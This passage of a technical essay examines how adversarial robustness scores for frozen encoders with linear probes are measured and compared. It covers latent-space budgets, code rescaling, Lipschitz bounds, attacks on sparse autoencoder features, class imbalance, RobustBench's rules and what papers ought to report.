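The attack should also be insensitive to the size of the probe's weights, which regularisation changes.

If one encoder's scores vary by 2 points across all these probes and two encoders differ by 20, most of that difference comes from the encoders. If the ranking depends on the probe, we can't tell from a single score which encoder is more robust. Cemgil and colleagues did part of this experiment by varying the number of labels.

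Fan and colleagues' results for four encoders, each with two probes, allow a rough version of the calculation. Under PGD, differences between the encoders' averages account for about 88% of the variation in the eight scores. The choice between standard and adversarial probe training accounts for about 11%, and the remaining 1% comes from some encoders gaining more than others. These shares apply only to this set, in which all four encoders had adversarial pretraining. Adding AP-DPE or a wider range of probes could change them considerably.

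Testing each probe on images designed to fool the others would help show how much of the score is due to the probe. If a change made for one probe also fools most of the others, it has probably moved the code in a direction that many classifiers depend on. If it fools only the probe it was made for, and new attacks designed for the other probes also fail, the weakness lies mainly in that probe's boundary.

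## How budgets compare in input space, in latent space and in text

A linear probe's boundary is flat in latent space, so the distance from a code to the boundary is easy to calculate. Latent-space attacks, which change the code directly, are an appealing test because they need no PGD, restarts or gradients through the encoder. The hard part is choosing the largest change to a code that should still count as small.

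### The exact distance from a code to the boundary

Suppose the probe correctly assigns the code $z$ to class $y$. Adding $\Delta z$ to the code changes the lead of $y$ over class $j$ by $(w_y - w_j)\cdot\Delta z$. If the change has size at most $r$, the attacker can reduce the lead by at most $r\,\|w_y - w_j\|_*$, where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual of the norm that measures the change. The dual of L2 is L2 itself. The dual of L∞ is the L1 norm, the sum of absolute values, because an L∞ attacker can move every coordinate by $r$ at once. The smallest change that produces a tie is therefore

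$$D(z) = \min_{j\neq y}\ \frac{s_y - s_j}{\|w_y - w_j\|_*}.$$

The class with the nearest decision boundary may not be the one with the second-highest score, because the distance to a boundary is the score gap divided by the norm of the weight difference. If one class scores 4 lower than the predicted class and the weight difference has norm 1, its boundary is 4 away. If another scores 6 lower and the weight difference has norm 3, its boundary is 2 away.

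For the code (2, 1), a two-class linear probe with weight difference (3, 4) and no offset scores one class higher than the other by 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. The L2 distance to the decision boundary is 10/√(3² + 4²) = 2, and the nearest boundary point is (0.8, −0.6). The L∞ distance is 10/(3 + 4), or about 1.43.

Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, use the same formula at any layer of a network, with the gradients of the scores in place of the weights. The formula is only an approximation for a layer deep inside a network, and it can be a poor one, according to *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024). It is exact for a linear probe, because the gradients are the weights. Gradient obfuscation can't affect it, and one pass over the test set gives the latent adversarial accuracy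 at every budget.

The result may still not apply to images. Suppose the encoder ends in a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Then no image has the code (0.8, −0.6). More generally, $3z_1 + 4z_2$ cannot be negative when both coordinates are non-negative, so no image can flip this prediction, even though the latent distance is only 2.

### Rescaling the codes

Multiplying every code by 10 and dividing the probe's weights by 10 changes the code to (20, 10) and the weight difference to (0.3, 0.4), but the lead is still 10. Every image gets the same prediction as before, and an input-space attack succeeds on the same images. But the L2 distance to the boundary is now 10/0.5 = 20, so an attack with a latent budget of 5 can change this example's prediction before the rescaling but not after it.

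Jiang and colleagues point out that multiplying one layer's weights in a ReLU network by a positive constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant rescales the activations between them without changing the network's output.

Stretching the codes in only one direction, rather than uniformly, can also change their distances from a probe's boundary. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations*, study how many codes lie close to the boundary to predict how many labels the probe will need. They show that stretching the codes perpendicular to the boundary by a factor $s$, and adjusting the probe to match, multiplies every distance by $s$, whereas stretching them parallel to a flat boundary changes no distance. An encoder can therefore look ten times as robust to latent attacks just because its codes are more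 spread out perpendicular to the boundary.

### Choosing a unit

The usual remedy is to divide the distance by a measure of how widely the codes vary. The table lists several such measures for L2 distances. The middle column gives changes to the codes that do not affect the result once the probe is adjusted to match.

| Unit for the distance | Harmless changes | What the unit assumes |
|---|---|---|
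| None | Rotation, shifting | Raw numbers mean the same in every encoder |
| Square root of the total variance | Uniform scaling, rotation, shifting | Variation that the probe ignores still belongs in the yardstick |
| Standard deviation of each coordinate | Scaling each coordinate separately, shifting | A coordinate that varies little is also hard to move |
| Average length of a code | Uniform scaling, rotation | The all-zero code means something |
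| Full covariance (whitening) | Any invertible linear map, shifting | Attacks move codes most easily where ordinary codes vary most |

Jiang and colleagues use the square root of the total variance, which is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates, as the unit of distance. *On margin-based generalization prediction* describes this as a partial solution. If the two coordinates in the example have standard deviations of 3 and 4, the unit is 5 and the normalised distance is 2/5 = 0.4. If the encoder also outputs a third coordinate with a standard deviation of 12, and the probe gives it no weight, the unit rises to 13 and the normalised distance drops to 0.15, even though the probe is exactly as easy to fool as before. The problem tends to be worse for longer codes, since each extra coordinate adds variance.

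A budget can also be a share of the average vector length. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) allow attacks on a small artificial model to change an input by 10% of the average input length. This is reasonable for their data because zero means that a feature is absent. In a code where zero has no such meaning, adding 100 to every coordinate and correcting the probe's offset would greatly enlarge the budget without changing any code's distance from the boundary.

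Whitening is the most thorough option. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the codes, the whitened distance to the boundary with class $j$ is

$$\frac{s_y - s_j}{\sqrt{(w_y - w_j)^{\top}\,\Sigma\,(w_y - w_j)}},$$

and the denominator is simply the standard deviation of the lead of $y$ over $j$ across ordinary images. No linear recoding can change this ratio. But it depends only on the scores, so it has stopped measuring anything about the arrangement of the codes, and its assumption about attacks is doubtful. Adversarial changes may well push codes in directions in which ordinary images hardly differ.

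The choice of coordinates and distance can change how probes rank. Zhang, Shen and colleagues fitted 160 probes, one for each combination of four image encoders and 40 pairs of CIFAR-100 classes, and ranked them by the concentration of codes near the boundary. The ranking for standardised coordinates had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the ranking for codes scaled to length 1, 0.37 with the ranking for raw codes and 0.23 with the ranking for whitened codes. Some of the disagreement may come from the probes, because a probe fitted to rescaled codes can learn a different boundary. Even with standardised coordinates, using one fixed distance for every probe (0.05), as a fixed latent budget does, gave a correlation of only 0.67 with the ranking that adapted the distance to each probe.

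### From distances between codes to distances between inputs

An encoder's Lipschitz constant $L$ connects the two spaces. It is the smallest number for which

$$\|f(x') - f(x)\| \le L\,\|x' - x\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs, so it limits how much the encoder can magnify a change. To flip the prediction, the code must move by at least $D$, and the input must therefore move by at least $D/L$. With $D = 2$ and $L = 8$, no input change smaller than 0.25 can flip the class. Multiplying the codes by 10 turns these into 20 and 80, and the ratio is still 0.25. This is the same kind of argument as the condition on predictions that Nern and colleagues proved, except that they used the furthest the code can move within a given budget.

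The radius and the budget must be in the same norm. If $L$ relates L2 changes in the input to L2 changes in the code, then 0.25 is an L2 radius, half the usual budget for CIFAR-10. An L∞ change of $\varepsilon$ to a CIFAR-10 image can have an L2 size of up to $55\varepsilon$, so the same constant guarantees safety only up to an L∞ budget of about 0.0045, or 1.15/255. A constant calculated directly for L∞ inputs might give a larger L∞ radius.

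The exact Lipschitz constant of a deep encoder is hard to find. Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, estimate a local version by adding noise to a test image and taking the largest ratio of latent change to input change they observe. The noise can miss larger ratios, so the estimate is useful for comparing networks but doesn't certify a radius.

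Even the exact constant can be far too cautious because, like Nern and colleagues' bound, it ignores the direction in which the code moves. A linear encoder shows how much this can cost. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, consider codes of the form $z = Wx$. For two classes, with $u$ as the probe's weight vector and $m$ as the lead of the correct class, they prove that the prediction can't change within

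$$\frac{m}{\|W^{\top}u\|_2}\ \text{ in L2}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{m}{\|W^{\top}u\|_1}\ \text{ in L∞},$$

and they extend this to more classes by checking each rival. Encoder and probe together are just one linear classifier on the input, so these radii are also the true distances to the boundary, if one ignores the limits of the pixel range. Rescaling has no effect on them because it leaves $W^{\top}u$ unchanged.

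Take an input of three numbers, (2, 1, 0), with

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0 & 1\\ 0 & 1 & -1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its code is (2, 1), as before, and with $u = (3, 4)$, $W^{\top}u = (3, 4, -1)$. The true L2 distance is 10/√26, or 1.96. The Lipschitz constant of this encoder is √3, so $D/L$ guarantees only 1.15. The guarantee is smaller than the true distance because changing the third number moves the two coordinates of the code in opposite directions, and the Lipschitz constant doesn't reflect that these effects mostly cancel for this probe.

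### Do sparse features help?

Steunou and colleagues compare principal component analysis (PCA), which summarises an image by a few weighted sums of its pixels, with a sparse version in which most of the weights are zero. They argue that zeros in $W$ shrink the norms of $W^{\top}u$ and so enlarge the certified radii, but their proof shows only that zeros shrink an upper bound on those norms. In the three-number example, replacing the −1 in $W$ with zero leaves the code of (2, 1, 0) unchanged, but $W^{\top}u$ becomes (3, 4, 3) and the L∞ radius falls from 10/8 = 1.25 to 10/10 = 1 because the cancellation is gone.

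The argument is more convincing for L∞ than for L2. In the paper's formulation, every component has an L2 norm of 1 in both methods. A component that spreads its weight evenly over all 784 pixels of an MNIST image has an L1 norm of √784 = 28. One that spreads its weight evenly over only 39 pixels, about the 5% kept in the paper, has an L1 norm of 6.2. For a probe that reads a single component, the same lead gives an L∞ radius 4.5 times as large with the sparse component as with the dense one, and the same L2 radius.

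The experiments fit this pattern. Under a single-step L∞ attack of size 0.1 on MNIST, accuracy fell below 80% with PCA but stayed above 95% with sparse PCA. Sparse PCA's advantage was generally smaller under L2 attacks. Steunou and colleagues ran these tests on a classifier with two hidden layers, to see whether the benefit extended beyond linear models, and they reported accuracy under attack, not certified accuracy. The exact certificates therefore remain untested on linear probes, the models they apply to.

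### Inner layers of adversarially trained networks

Kumari and colleagues asked whether a network trained to resist attacks on its input also resists attacks on its inner layers. They took networks trained by Mądry's method and ran PGD on the output of a chosen layer in each. They set the latent budget in proportion to the average shift that adversarial images cause in that output, measuring each shift by its largest change in any coordinate. This removes the scaling problem, since multiplying the layer's output by 10 also multiplies the budget by 10.

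With these budgets, adversarial accuracy was lower for attacks on the inner layers than for attacks on the input. It generally fell with depth and then recovered somewhat in the last layers. The deepest layer attacked comes just before the class scores, where a linear probe would usually read its code, so the layer that matters most for probes was not the most fragile.

Some of this fragility arises because the latent budget is set by the largest shift in any one coordinate. Suppose an adversarial image moves one of 1,000 coordinates by 1 and the others by 0.1. The L∞ shift is 1, so the latent attacker may move all 1,000 coordinates by 1. If every coordinate has a weight of 1, the image can change the score by at most 100.9, while the latent attacker can change it by 1,000. The latent attacker can therefore combine changes in ways that no image within the budget does.

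A further experiment supports this reading. Kumari and colleagues searched for images whose inner-layer outputs matched the damaging ones they had found. This attack left accuracy at 47.46% on CIFAR-10, compared with 47.41% for ordinary PGD, and at 22.87% on CIFAR-100, compared with 23.01%. It was somewhat more effective than PGD on MNIST, where accuracy was 90.78% compared with 92.52%. Evidently, changes to the input could not exploit most of the weakness inside these networks.

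Latent attacks can be useful for training even if their success rate is a poor measure of robustness to altered images. On CIFAR-10, two more epochs of training with attacks on both the input and one inner layer raised accuracy under 100-step PGD to 53.0%, compared with 46.2% after two more epochs of ordinary adversarial training. Adding random noise to the layer instead of attacking it gave 46.4%.

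### The split-computing comparison

In split computing, a phone runs the first layers of a network and sends the resulting code to a server, which runs the rest. Someone who intercepts the transmission can alter the code directly, so a latent-space attack is a realistic threat. *Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing* (Zhang, Abdi and colleagues, 2023) compares such attacks with attacks on the input image, using 1,000 ImageNet images that the networks classified correctly. The table gives the percentage of PGD attacks that succeeded on the input image and on the output of the first, third and last of a network's five blocks.

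| Network and budget | Input | First block | Third block | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, 0.003 | 98.8 | 50.3 | 22.3 | 6.5 |
| VGG16, 0.015 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 93.5 | 35.2 |
| ResNet152, 0.003 | 88.1 | 65.5 | 43.1 | 1.6 |
| ResNet152, 0.015 | 99.4 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 7.3 |

The authors conclude that codes are more robust than inputs, and deep codes more robust than shallow ones. Their proof assumes that the two attacks cause the same "information distortion", which they define as the information about the label that is lost between the input and the code. But in the experiments they equate the numerical budgets, which is a different condition. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, while the codes have no fixed range, as the authors note, so a change of 0.003 could be large for one layer and negligible for another.

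The effect of a latent budget depends on the scale of the latent code, so equal budgets in input and latent space are not directly comparable. In one experiment on a small MNIST network, with an L∞ budget of 0.05, accuracy was 78.6% under an attack on the input and 88.6% under an attack on the second layer's output. At 0.10, the latent attack reduced accuracy to 20.6%. Halving the second layer's outputs and doubling the weights applied to them would leave the network's predictions unchanged, but a latent budget of 0.05 would then have the same effect as 0.10 did before. At 0.05, accuracy would be 78.6% under the input attack and 20.6% under the latent attack, so the same classifier would appear more vulnerable to latent attacks than to input attacks, instead of less.

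Even within the input space, a budget of 0.003 means different things for different attacks. For L∞ attacks, it is the largest change allowed to any value, about 0.8/255. For L2 attacks, it is the mean squared change allowed, which permits a typical change of √0.003 ≈ 0.055 per value, or about 14/255.

Equal numerical budgets did not make the comparison fair. The success rates apply to an interceptor who can change each transmitted number by at most 0.003, perhaps because the server would notice a larger change, but they don't establish that codes are inherently safer than images. Kumari and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with a budget based on the shift that image attacks cause. Their networks had also been adversarially trained, which makes the input harder to attack, so the choice of budget may not explain the whole disagreement. Running both budget rules on the same networks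 would be a useful next step.

### Why edits to text have no natural norm

Language models read text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a number, but the numbers are only labels, so token 501 is no closer in meaning to token 500 than to token 9,000. Counting edits doesn't capture meaning either, because replacing "good" with "great" and replacing it with "bad" each count as one edit. The model also turns each token into a vector, and a researcher could measure distances between these vectors, but most points between them correspond to no token, and the scale of the vectors is as arbitrary as that of any other code.

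A single edit to a text can change the right answer, since inserting "not" may reverse the meaning of a sentence. A Lipschitz bound is also much weaker for text. If one edit can move the code by up to $L$, the bound is $D/L$ edits, which rules out nothing unless $D/L > 1$.

One advantage of counting edits is that the attacker has finitely many options. For a 20-token text and a vocabulary of 100,000, about 2 million texts differ from the original by one replacement. With enough computing time, a researcher could test them all and obtain the exact adversarial accuracy. For two replacements, there are about 1.9 trillion such texts.

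### Sparse autoencoders under one-token changes

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the robustness of sparse codes for three language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their budget allowed the attack to replace one token or add one at the end. They justify counting edits by assuming that a text's meaning changes roughly in proportion to the number of edits, with a lower and an upper limit on the change per edit. The lower limit rules out exact paraphrases, and without values for the limits, the assumption barely constrains how much a single token can change the meaning.

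They define success by which features (entries of the sparse code) are active. One measure is the overlap between the most active features of two texts, and the other is whether a chosen feature switches on or off. Rescaling the code doesn't affect switching, since a feature with a value of zero stays at zero.

Changing one token nearly doubled the overlap with an unrelated text, or reduced the overlap with the original text to between 20% and 30%. Attacks could switch more than 60% of the features they targeted, and about 90% when the aim was to switch them off. They failed consistently only when trying to switch on the least active features, many of which probably never activate for any text. These results are averages over separate attacks at every position in the text. A worst-case score would count only the most damaging position, so the true vulnerability at this budget is at least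 as high.

Replacing one word with a synonym that was not chosen adversarially left an overlap of 66% to 73%. This is strong evidence that the set of active features is sensitive to wording, because a synonym should hardly change the meaning. None of the individual features the team monitored switched on or off, but these were the most and least active features, which are the hardest to switch.

Part of the sensitivity may come from the sparse autoencoders' final encoding step. Some of the tested autoencoders set a feature to zero unless it exceeds a threshold, and others keep only a fixed number of the largest features. In both cases, a tiny change in the language model's activations can make a feature jump from zero to a substantial value, so the step has no finite Lipschitz constant and $D/L$ gives no guarantee. Gorton and Lewis found that, at the same sparsity, sparse autoencoders reconstruct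 the activations of adversarially trained image networks more accurately than those of ordinary ones, but they didn't attack the sparse codes.

Li and colleagues also trained linear probes to recognise a general property of each text, such as whether a headline was about business. The altered texts raised the probes' rate of missed cases by 0 to 4.5 percentage points. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the language model's own representation had barely changed. But the attacks targeted the sparse features, not the probes, so the small increase does not measure the probes' adversarial accuracy. The probes also read the language model's activations rather than the sparse code. A probe on the sparse code could do better than the overlap suggests if its weights were concentrated on stable features, but testing this would require an attack on that probe's own scores.

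## When scores can be compared across models

Two probes' scores may not be comparable even when the attack and its budget are the same. One probe may have an easier task, smaller images, or an encoder that the attack works poorly against.

### Class balance

The CelebA results for AVAE look very uneven. Cemgil and colleagues attacked its probes with 20 steps of PGD and 10 restarts, at an L∞ budget of 0.1. The table compares four of their results, in percent, with the accuracy of a probe that always gives the more common answer.

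| Attribute | AVAE, ε = 0 | AVAE, ε = 0.1 | Always the common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | 97.9 | 85.2 | 98 |
| Moustache | 96.1 | 91.5 | 96 |
| Smiling | 77.7 | 3.6 | 52 |
| Lipstick | 81.0 | 7.3 | 53 |

The last column follows from CelebA's own labels. Of its roughly 200,000 photographs, about 2% show a bald person, 4% a moustache, 48% a smile and 47% lipstick. (The shares in the test images may be slightly different.)

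A probe that always answers "not bald" keeps its 98% accuracy at every attack budget, because no change to the image affects its answer. Under attack, AVAE's baldness probe is 13 points less accurate than that. Its moustache probe has the highest accuracy under attack in the table, but is about 4 points less accurate than a constant answer. Even without an attack, these two probes do no better than a constant answer, so their accuracy is hardly evidence that they detect baldness or moustaches. The smile and lipstick probes beat a constant answer by more than 25 points on clean images, so they clearly detect something, but the attack makes them wrong almost every time.

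The paper's full results cover 17 attributes and five encoders trained for robustness, and none of the 85 scores at a budget of 0.1 reaches the accuracy of always giving the more common answer. The closest is for straight hair, where the probe's accuracy on one Smooth Encoder falls only from 78.7% to 77.3%. About 79% of the faces don't have that label, so this probe may be predicting "no" for nearly every face.

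Imbalance alone doesn't produce a high score. On an ordinary VAE, the baldness probe's accuracy falls from 97.9% to 2.1% under attack, and the moustache probe's falls from 94.9% to 0.7%. AVAE has evidently made it much harder to push codes across these boundaries, and comparing two encoders on the same attribute is a fair way to show this. But a score of 91.5% doesn't mean that a user could rely on the probe to find moustaches in altered photographs.

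Separate scores for each class would settle this. Let $\pi$ be the share of faces with a moustache, and $A_1$ and $A_0$ the adversarial accuracies on faces with and without one. The overall score is

$$A = \pi A_1 + (1-\pi)A_0 .$$

With $\pi$ = 4.2% and $A$ = 91.5%, $A_1$ could be anything from 0% to 100%, while $A_0$ would fall only from 95.5% to 91.1% over that range. The balanced adversarial accuracy, which is the average of $A_1$ and $A_0$, could therefore be anywhere from 48% to 96%. A probe that gives every input the same answer always scores 50% on this measure.

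### Clean accuracy

Suppose an attack lowers one probe's accuracy from 95% to 60% and another's from 70% to 56%. The first has the higher adversarial accuracy, but it keeps only 63% of its clean accuracy, while the second keeps 80%. (The share kept is 100% minus the attack success rate.)

Adversarial accuracy is the share of attacked images that a probe classifies correctly. If a share $q$ of all images is under attack, the first probe's overall accuracy is $95 - 35q$ percent and the second's is $70 - 14q$ percent. The first is higher for every possible $q$, so a user has no reason to choose the second, even though it loses less accuracy under attack.

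The retained share measures how much of a probe's original accuracy survives the attack, which is closer to measuring the stability of the codes. But each probe's share is computed on a different set of images, and the 70% that the weaker probe gets right may well be the easier ones. A fairer comparison computes both shares on only the images that both probes classify correctly before the attack.

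The two measures also rank real encoders differently. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* reports ImageNet probe accuracy averaged over all its attacks. Accuracy falls from 76.1% to 34.5% for the supervised encoder and from 68.9% to 32.1% for SimCLR. The supervised encoder ranks fifth of eight by accuracy under attack and seventh by the share of accuracy retained, while SimCLR moves from last to fifth. The paper's main comparisons use the percentage drop, which partly explains why it describes the self-supervised encoders as more robust.

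Neither measure shows how much clean accuracy an encoder loses when it is made robust. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust image classifiers with standard ones of the same or a similar architecture. For L∞ budgets, the robust models' clean accuracy averaged 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 points lower on CIFAR-100. About half of the matches are approximate, and with exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap is 14.0 points.

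The natural reference for a probe is the same kind of probe on an undefended encoder. The main CelebA table in the AVAE paper omits the ordinary VAE because its adversarial accuracy is close to zero. The appendix includes it, and the smile probe's clean accuracy is 87.7% on the VAE and 78.5% on AVAE. The main table therefore omits a 9-point loss in clean accuracy on a task where AVAE still has almost no accuracy under attack.

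### Image size and preprocessing

An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows a change with an L2 size of up to about 1.7 in a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values. A 224 × 224 colour image, the usual size for ImageNet encoders, has 150,528 values, which raises the limit to 12.2. How much the attacker gains from this depends on the encoder, not just on the sevenfold increase in L2 size. The extra values would not help if the encoder began by averaging each 7 × 7 block of pixels, but they give the attacker many more options if it relies on fine detail.

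With a fixed L2 budget, larger images have the opposite effect. A budget of 0.5 spread evenly over all the values changes each one by 0.33/255 in the larger image, a seventh of the change in the smaller one.

Researchers often enlarge small images to suit an encoder trained on bigger ones, and must then decide whether the attack budget applies before or after the enlargement. An attacker can change 3,072 values before it and 150,528 after it. With the common resizing methods that copy or average neighbouring pixels, every change allowed before the enlargement produces one that is also allowed after it. The true adversarial accuracy for L∞ attacks after resizing can therefore be lower than for attacks before it, but never higher. Nern and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images by different amounts and found that the size also affects the score.

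Normalisation can shrink an attack budget unnoticed. For many ImageNet encoders, each colour channel is normalised by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which is about 0.225 on the 0 to 1 scale. If a researcher applies a budget of 8/255 to the normalised values, the attacker can change the original pixels by only about 1.8/255.

The self-supervised comparison seems to use a budget of 0.25/255 for one of its PGD attacks. Ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so saving the attacked image to one would round every value back to the original. The attack is still a valid test of how the encoder behaves on continuous inputs, but nobody could carry it out with an ordinary image file.

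### Equal settings, unequal attacks

Giving two models the same attack with the same number of steps seems fair. But the measured accuracy $\hat A$ is the true accuracy $A$ plus an error $e$, the share of images that the attack should have broken and didn't. For two models,

$$\hat A_1 - \hat A_2 = (A_1 - A_2) + (e_1 - e_2).$$

The errors in two models' scores cancel only if the attack misses equally many images on both models. Identical attack settings can leave very different errors if one model has smooth gradients and the other has flat regions.

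Some RobustBench entries show how this can reverse a result. MeanSparse, a 2024 method, modifies a network after adversarial training by adding an operation that suppresses small deviations of its features from their averages. The table gives adversarial accuracy in percent at 8/255, from copies of the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 rankings made in April 2026.

| Original network | Original, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known attack |
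|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

Under AutoAttack, the added operation seems to raise all three networks' scores by 1 to 2 points. The better attack combines APGD with backward pass differentiable approximation, the method that broke thermometer encoding. Under that attack, all three modified networks score lower than the originals. Bunzel uses only the AutoAttack figures and therefore names MeanSparse the most robust model on both datasets.

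Larger errors also occur. A defence that adds a neural differential equation to an existing network scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, compared with 66.58% for the original network. Adversarial examples made on the original network lowered the defended network's accuracy to 64.20%. Giving the random search 30 restarts lowered the accuracy of Xiao's CIFAR-10 model to 7.4%, from 18.5% under AutoAttack. With a frozen encoder, changing only the attack's objective can change the score even more, as the DeACL results on CIFAR-10 showed.

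The best estimate of $A$ for each model is therefore the worst result over all the attacks that anyone has tried on it. This holds even when one model has faced more attacks than another, because an adversarial example for one model remains valid no matter how thoroughly the other was tested. However, comparing these estimates is unfair to the model that was attacked more, since the other may have weaknesses that no one has looked for. Researchers who propose a new encoder should therefore put as much work into attacking their own model as into attacking the baseline.

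An average over attacks cannot replace the worst result. Croce and colleagues mention averaging among the criticisms of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark that tested many combinations of attacks and defences.

### Test images and training runs

Attacks take a lot of compute, so many papers use only 1,000 test images. If the attack leaves 50% of them correctly classified, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/1000}$, or 1.6 points, and the 95% margin is about 3 points either way. With 10,000 images, the margin is about 1 point. The margin for the difference between two probes tested on separate sets of 1,000 images is about 4.4 points.

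Testing both probes on the same images can give a much smaller margin. Images that both get right under attack, or both get wrong, don't affect the difference between the scores. Let $b$ be the number that only the first probe survives and $c$ the number that only the second survives. The difference is $(b-c)/N$, and its standard error is approximately

$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}\,}.$$

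Suppose the first probe survives on 500 of 1,000 images and the second on 530. If only the first survives on $b = 20$ images and only the second on $c = 50$, the second leads by 3 points with a margin of 1.6, and the lead is probably real. If $b = 200$ and $c = 230$, the lead is still 3 points but the margin is 4.1, so the lead could easily be chance. The totals are the same in both cases, so a reader can only tell them apart if the paper gives results for individual images.

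The top two entries on the CIFAR-10 ranking score 73.71% and 73.10%, a gap of 61 images in a test set of 10,000. If the two models disagree on fewer than about 970 images, the gap is larger than sampling error would normally produce. Disagreement that low seems likely, because the second model was made by adding MeanSparse to the first, but the two scores alone don't confirm it.

Using more test images doesn't reduce the variation from training. Retraining the same encoder from a different random start changes the score, and scores for bottleneck models varied widely between runs. The AVAE paper gives two sets of CelebA results that suggest how large the effect can be. Accuracy under attack for eyeglasses is 68.9% in the main table and 71.7% in the appendix, and clean accuracy for necklaces is 86.1% in the main table and 88.2% in the appendix. The paper doesn't explain the differences. If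 both tables use the same test images, separate training runs of the encoder or the probe are a plausible cause.

If five training runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, their average has a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points, even with unlimited test images. Each run must train the encoder again, because fitting five probes to one trained encoder measures only the variation due to the probe.

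Papers also need to summarize their runs in the same way. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across runs, the best of ten runs will typically be about 3 points above the average. A new method scored by its best run could therefore appear to beat an equally good baseline scored by its mean.

### RobustBench's rules and current standing

RobustBench avoids several of these problems by setting the test conditions in advance. Croce and colleagues use an L∞ budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and an L2 budget of 0.5 for both CIFAR datasets. They run AutoAttack themselves instead of accepting the developers' figures.

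They accept only classifiers that meet three conditions:

- The gradient with respect to the input is generally not zero.
- The same input always gives the same output.
- Making a prediction doesn't involve solving an optimisation problem.

Models that break these rules often make standard attacks fail without becoming much more robust, and Croce and colleagues know of no standard test that works for all of them. They acknowledge that this may bias the ranking and say they will relax the rules if a reliable test appears.

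AutoAttack also raises a warning when its result may be unreliable, and anyone can submit a stronger attack. The warning appears beside the neural differential equation model and Xiao's model, where AutoAttack was wrong by 7 and 11 points. The MeanSparse models have no warning, but AutoAttack was wrong by 2 to 3 points on them, enough to change the order of the top models.

In 2021, the leading CIFAR-10 model in the ranking had an adversarial accuracy of 66.56% under L∞ attacks. In the April 2026 copy of the ranking, the leader has 73.71% under attack and 93.68% on clean images. A standard network in the same table has 94.78% on clean images and 0.0% under attack, and Mądry's adversarially trained network has 44.04% under attack. The latent-attack training of Kumari and colleagues had reached 53.0% under PGD but is listed at 49.12%. The CIFAR-100 leader has an adversarial accuracy of 42.66%.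 According to Bunzel, the newest models in the ranking date from 2024, so the best published method may be missing from it.

Even under fixed rules, differences in training data make scores hard to compare. The ranking marks models that used extra data, but it lists the CIFAR-10 leader as using none, although that model's training included 300 million synthetic images. The problem is worse for encoders, since nearly all of them are trained on a large dataset before anyone fits a probe.

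A VAE encoder that outputs its mean code, with a linear classifier on top, meets all three conditions for entering RobustBench, as do most self-supervised image encoders. Kuzina and colleagues' sampling defence would not qualify, because its output is random. But a frozen encoder with a probe would be ranked against networks that learned every weight from the labels, because RobustBench has no separate ranking for frozen encoders. It also has no rule for how to train a probe. It covers only three image datasets, so it can't test whether an encoder is robust on several tasks, and it doesn't cover sparse autoencoders or text. For each norm, it uses only one budget per dataset, so it can't show whether models would rank differently at other budgets.

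RobustBench could still be useful here because it offers more than 80 trained networks through one software library. A researcher could remove the last layer from each, treat the rest as a frozen encoder, and fit the same kind of probe to all of them on a new dataset. This would rank the encoders under the same attack, budget and probe training method.

### What a paper must report

For someone else to reuse a probe's score, the paper needs to give at least the following.

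1. **The encoder:** the exact weights, what data it learned from (synthetic images included), which layer supplies the code, and the radius and norm of any attacks used in training.
2. **The probe:** its loss, its regularisation, the images it was fitted to, and whether any of them were under attack. Releasing its weights is better still.
3. **The test set:** which images, how many, and the share in each class, with adversarial accuracy for each class if the shares are unequal.
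4. **The input:** image size, resizing method, pixel range and normalisation, and the point in this sequence where the budget applies.
5. **The attack:** norm, budgets, losses, steps, step size and restarts, along with anything done to adapt it to the encoder.
6. **The scores:** clean accuracy, accuracy under each attack and under all of them combined, and the same figures for an undefended encoder of the same architecture.
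7. **The variation:** how many times the encoder was trained, with the mean and spread of the results.

A small data file can replace many of the summary figures. It needs one row per test image, giving the true class, the prediction on the clean image, and whether each attack succeeded at each budget. From this, a reader can calculate the attack success rate, the accuracy for each class and the worst result over all attacks, and run a paired test against any other encoder tested on the same images.
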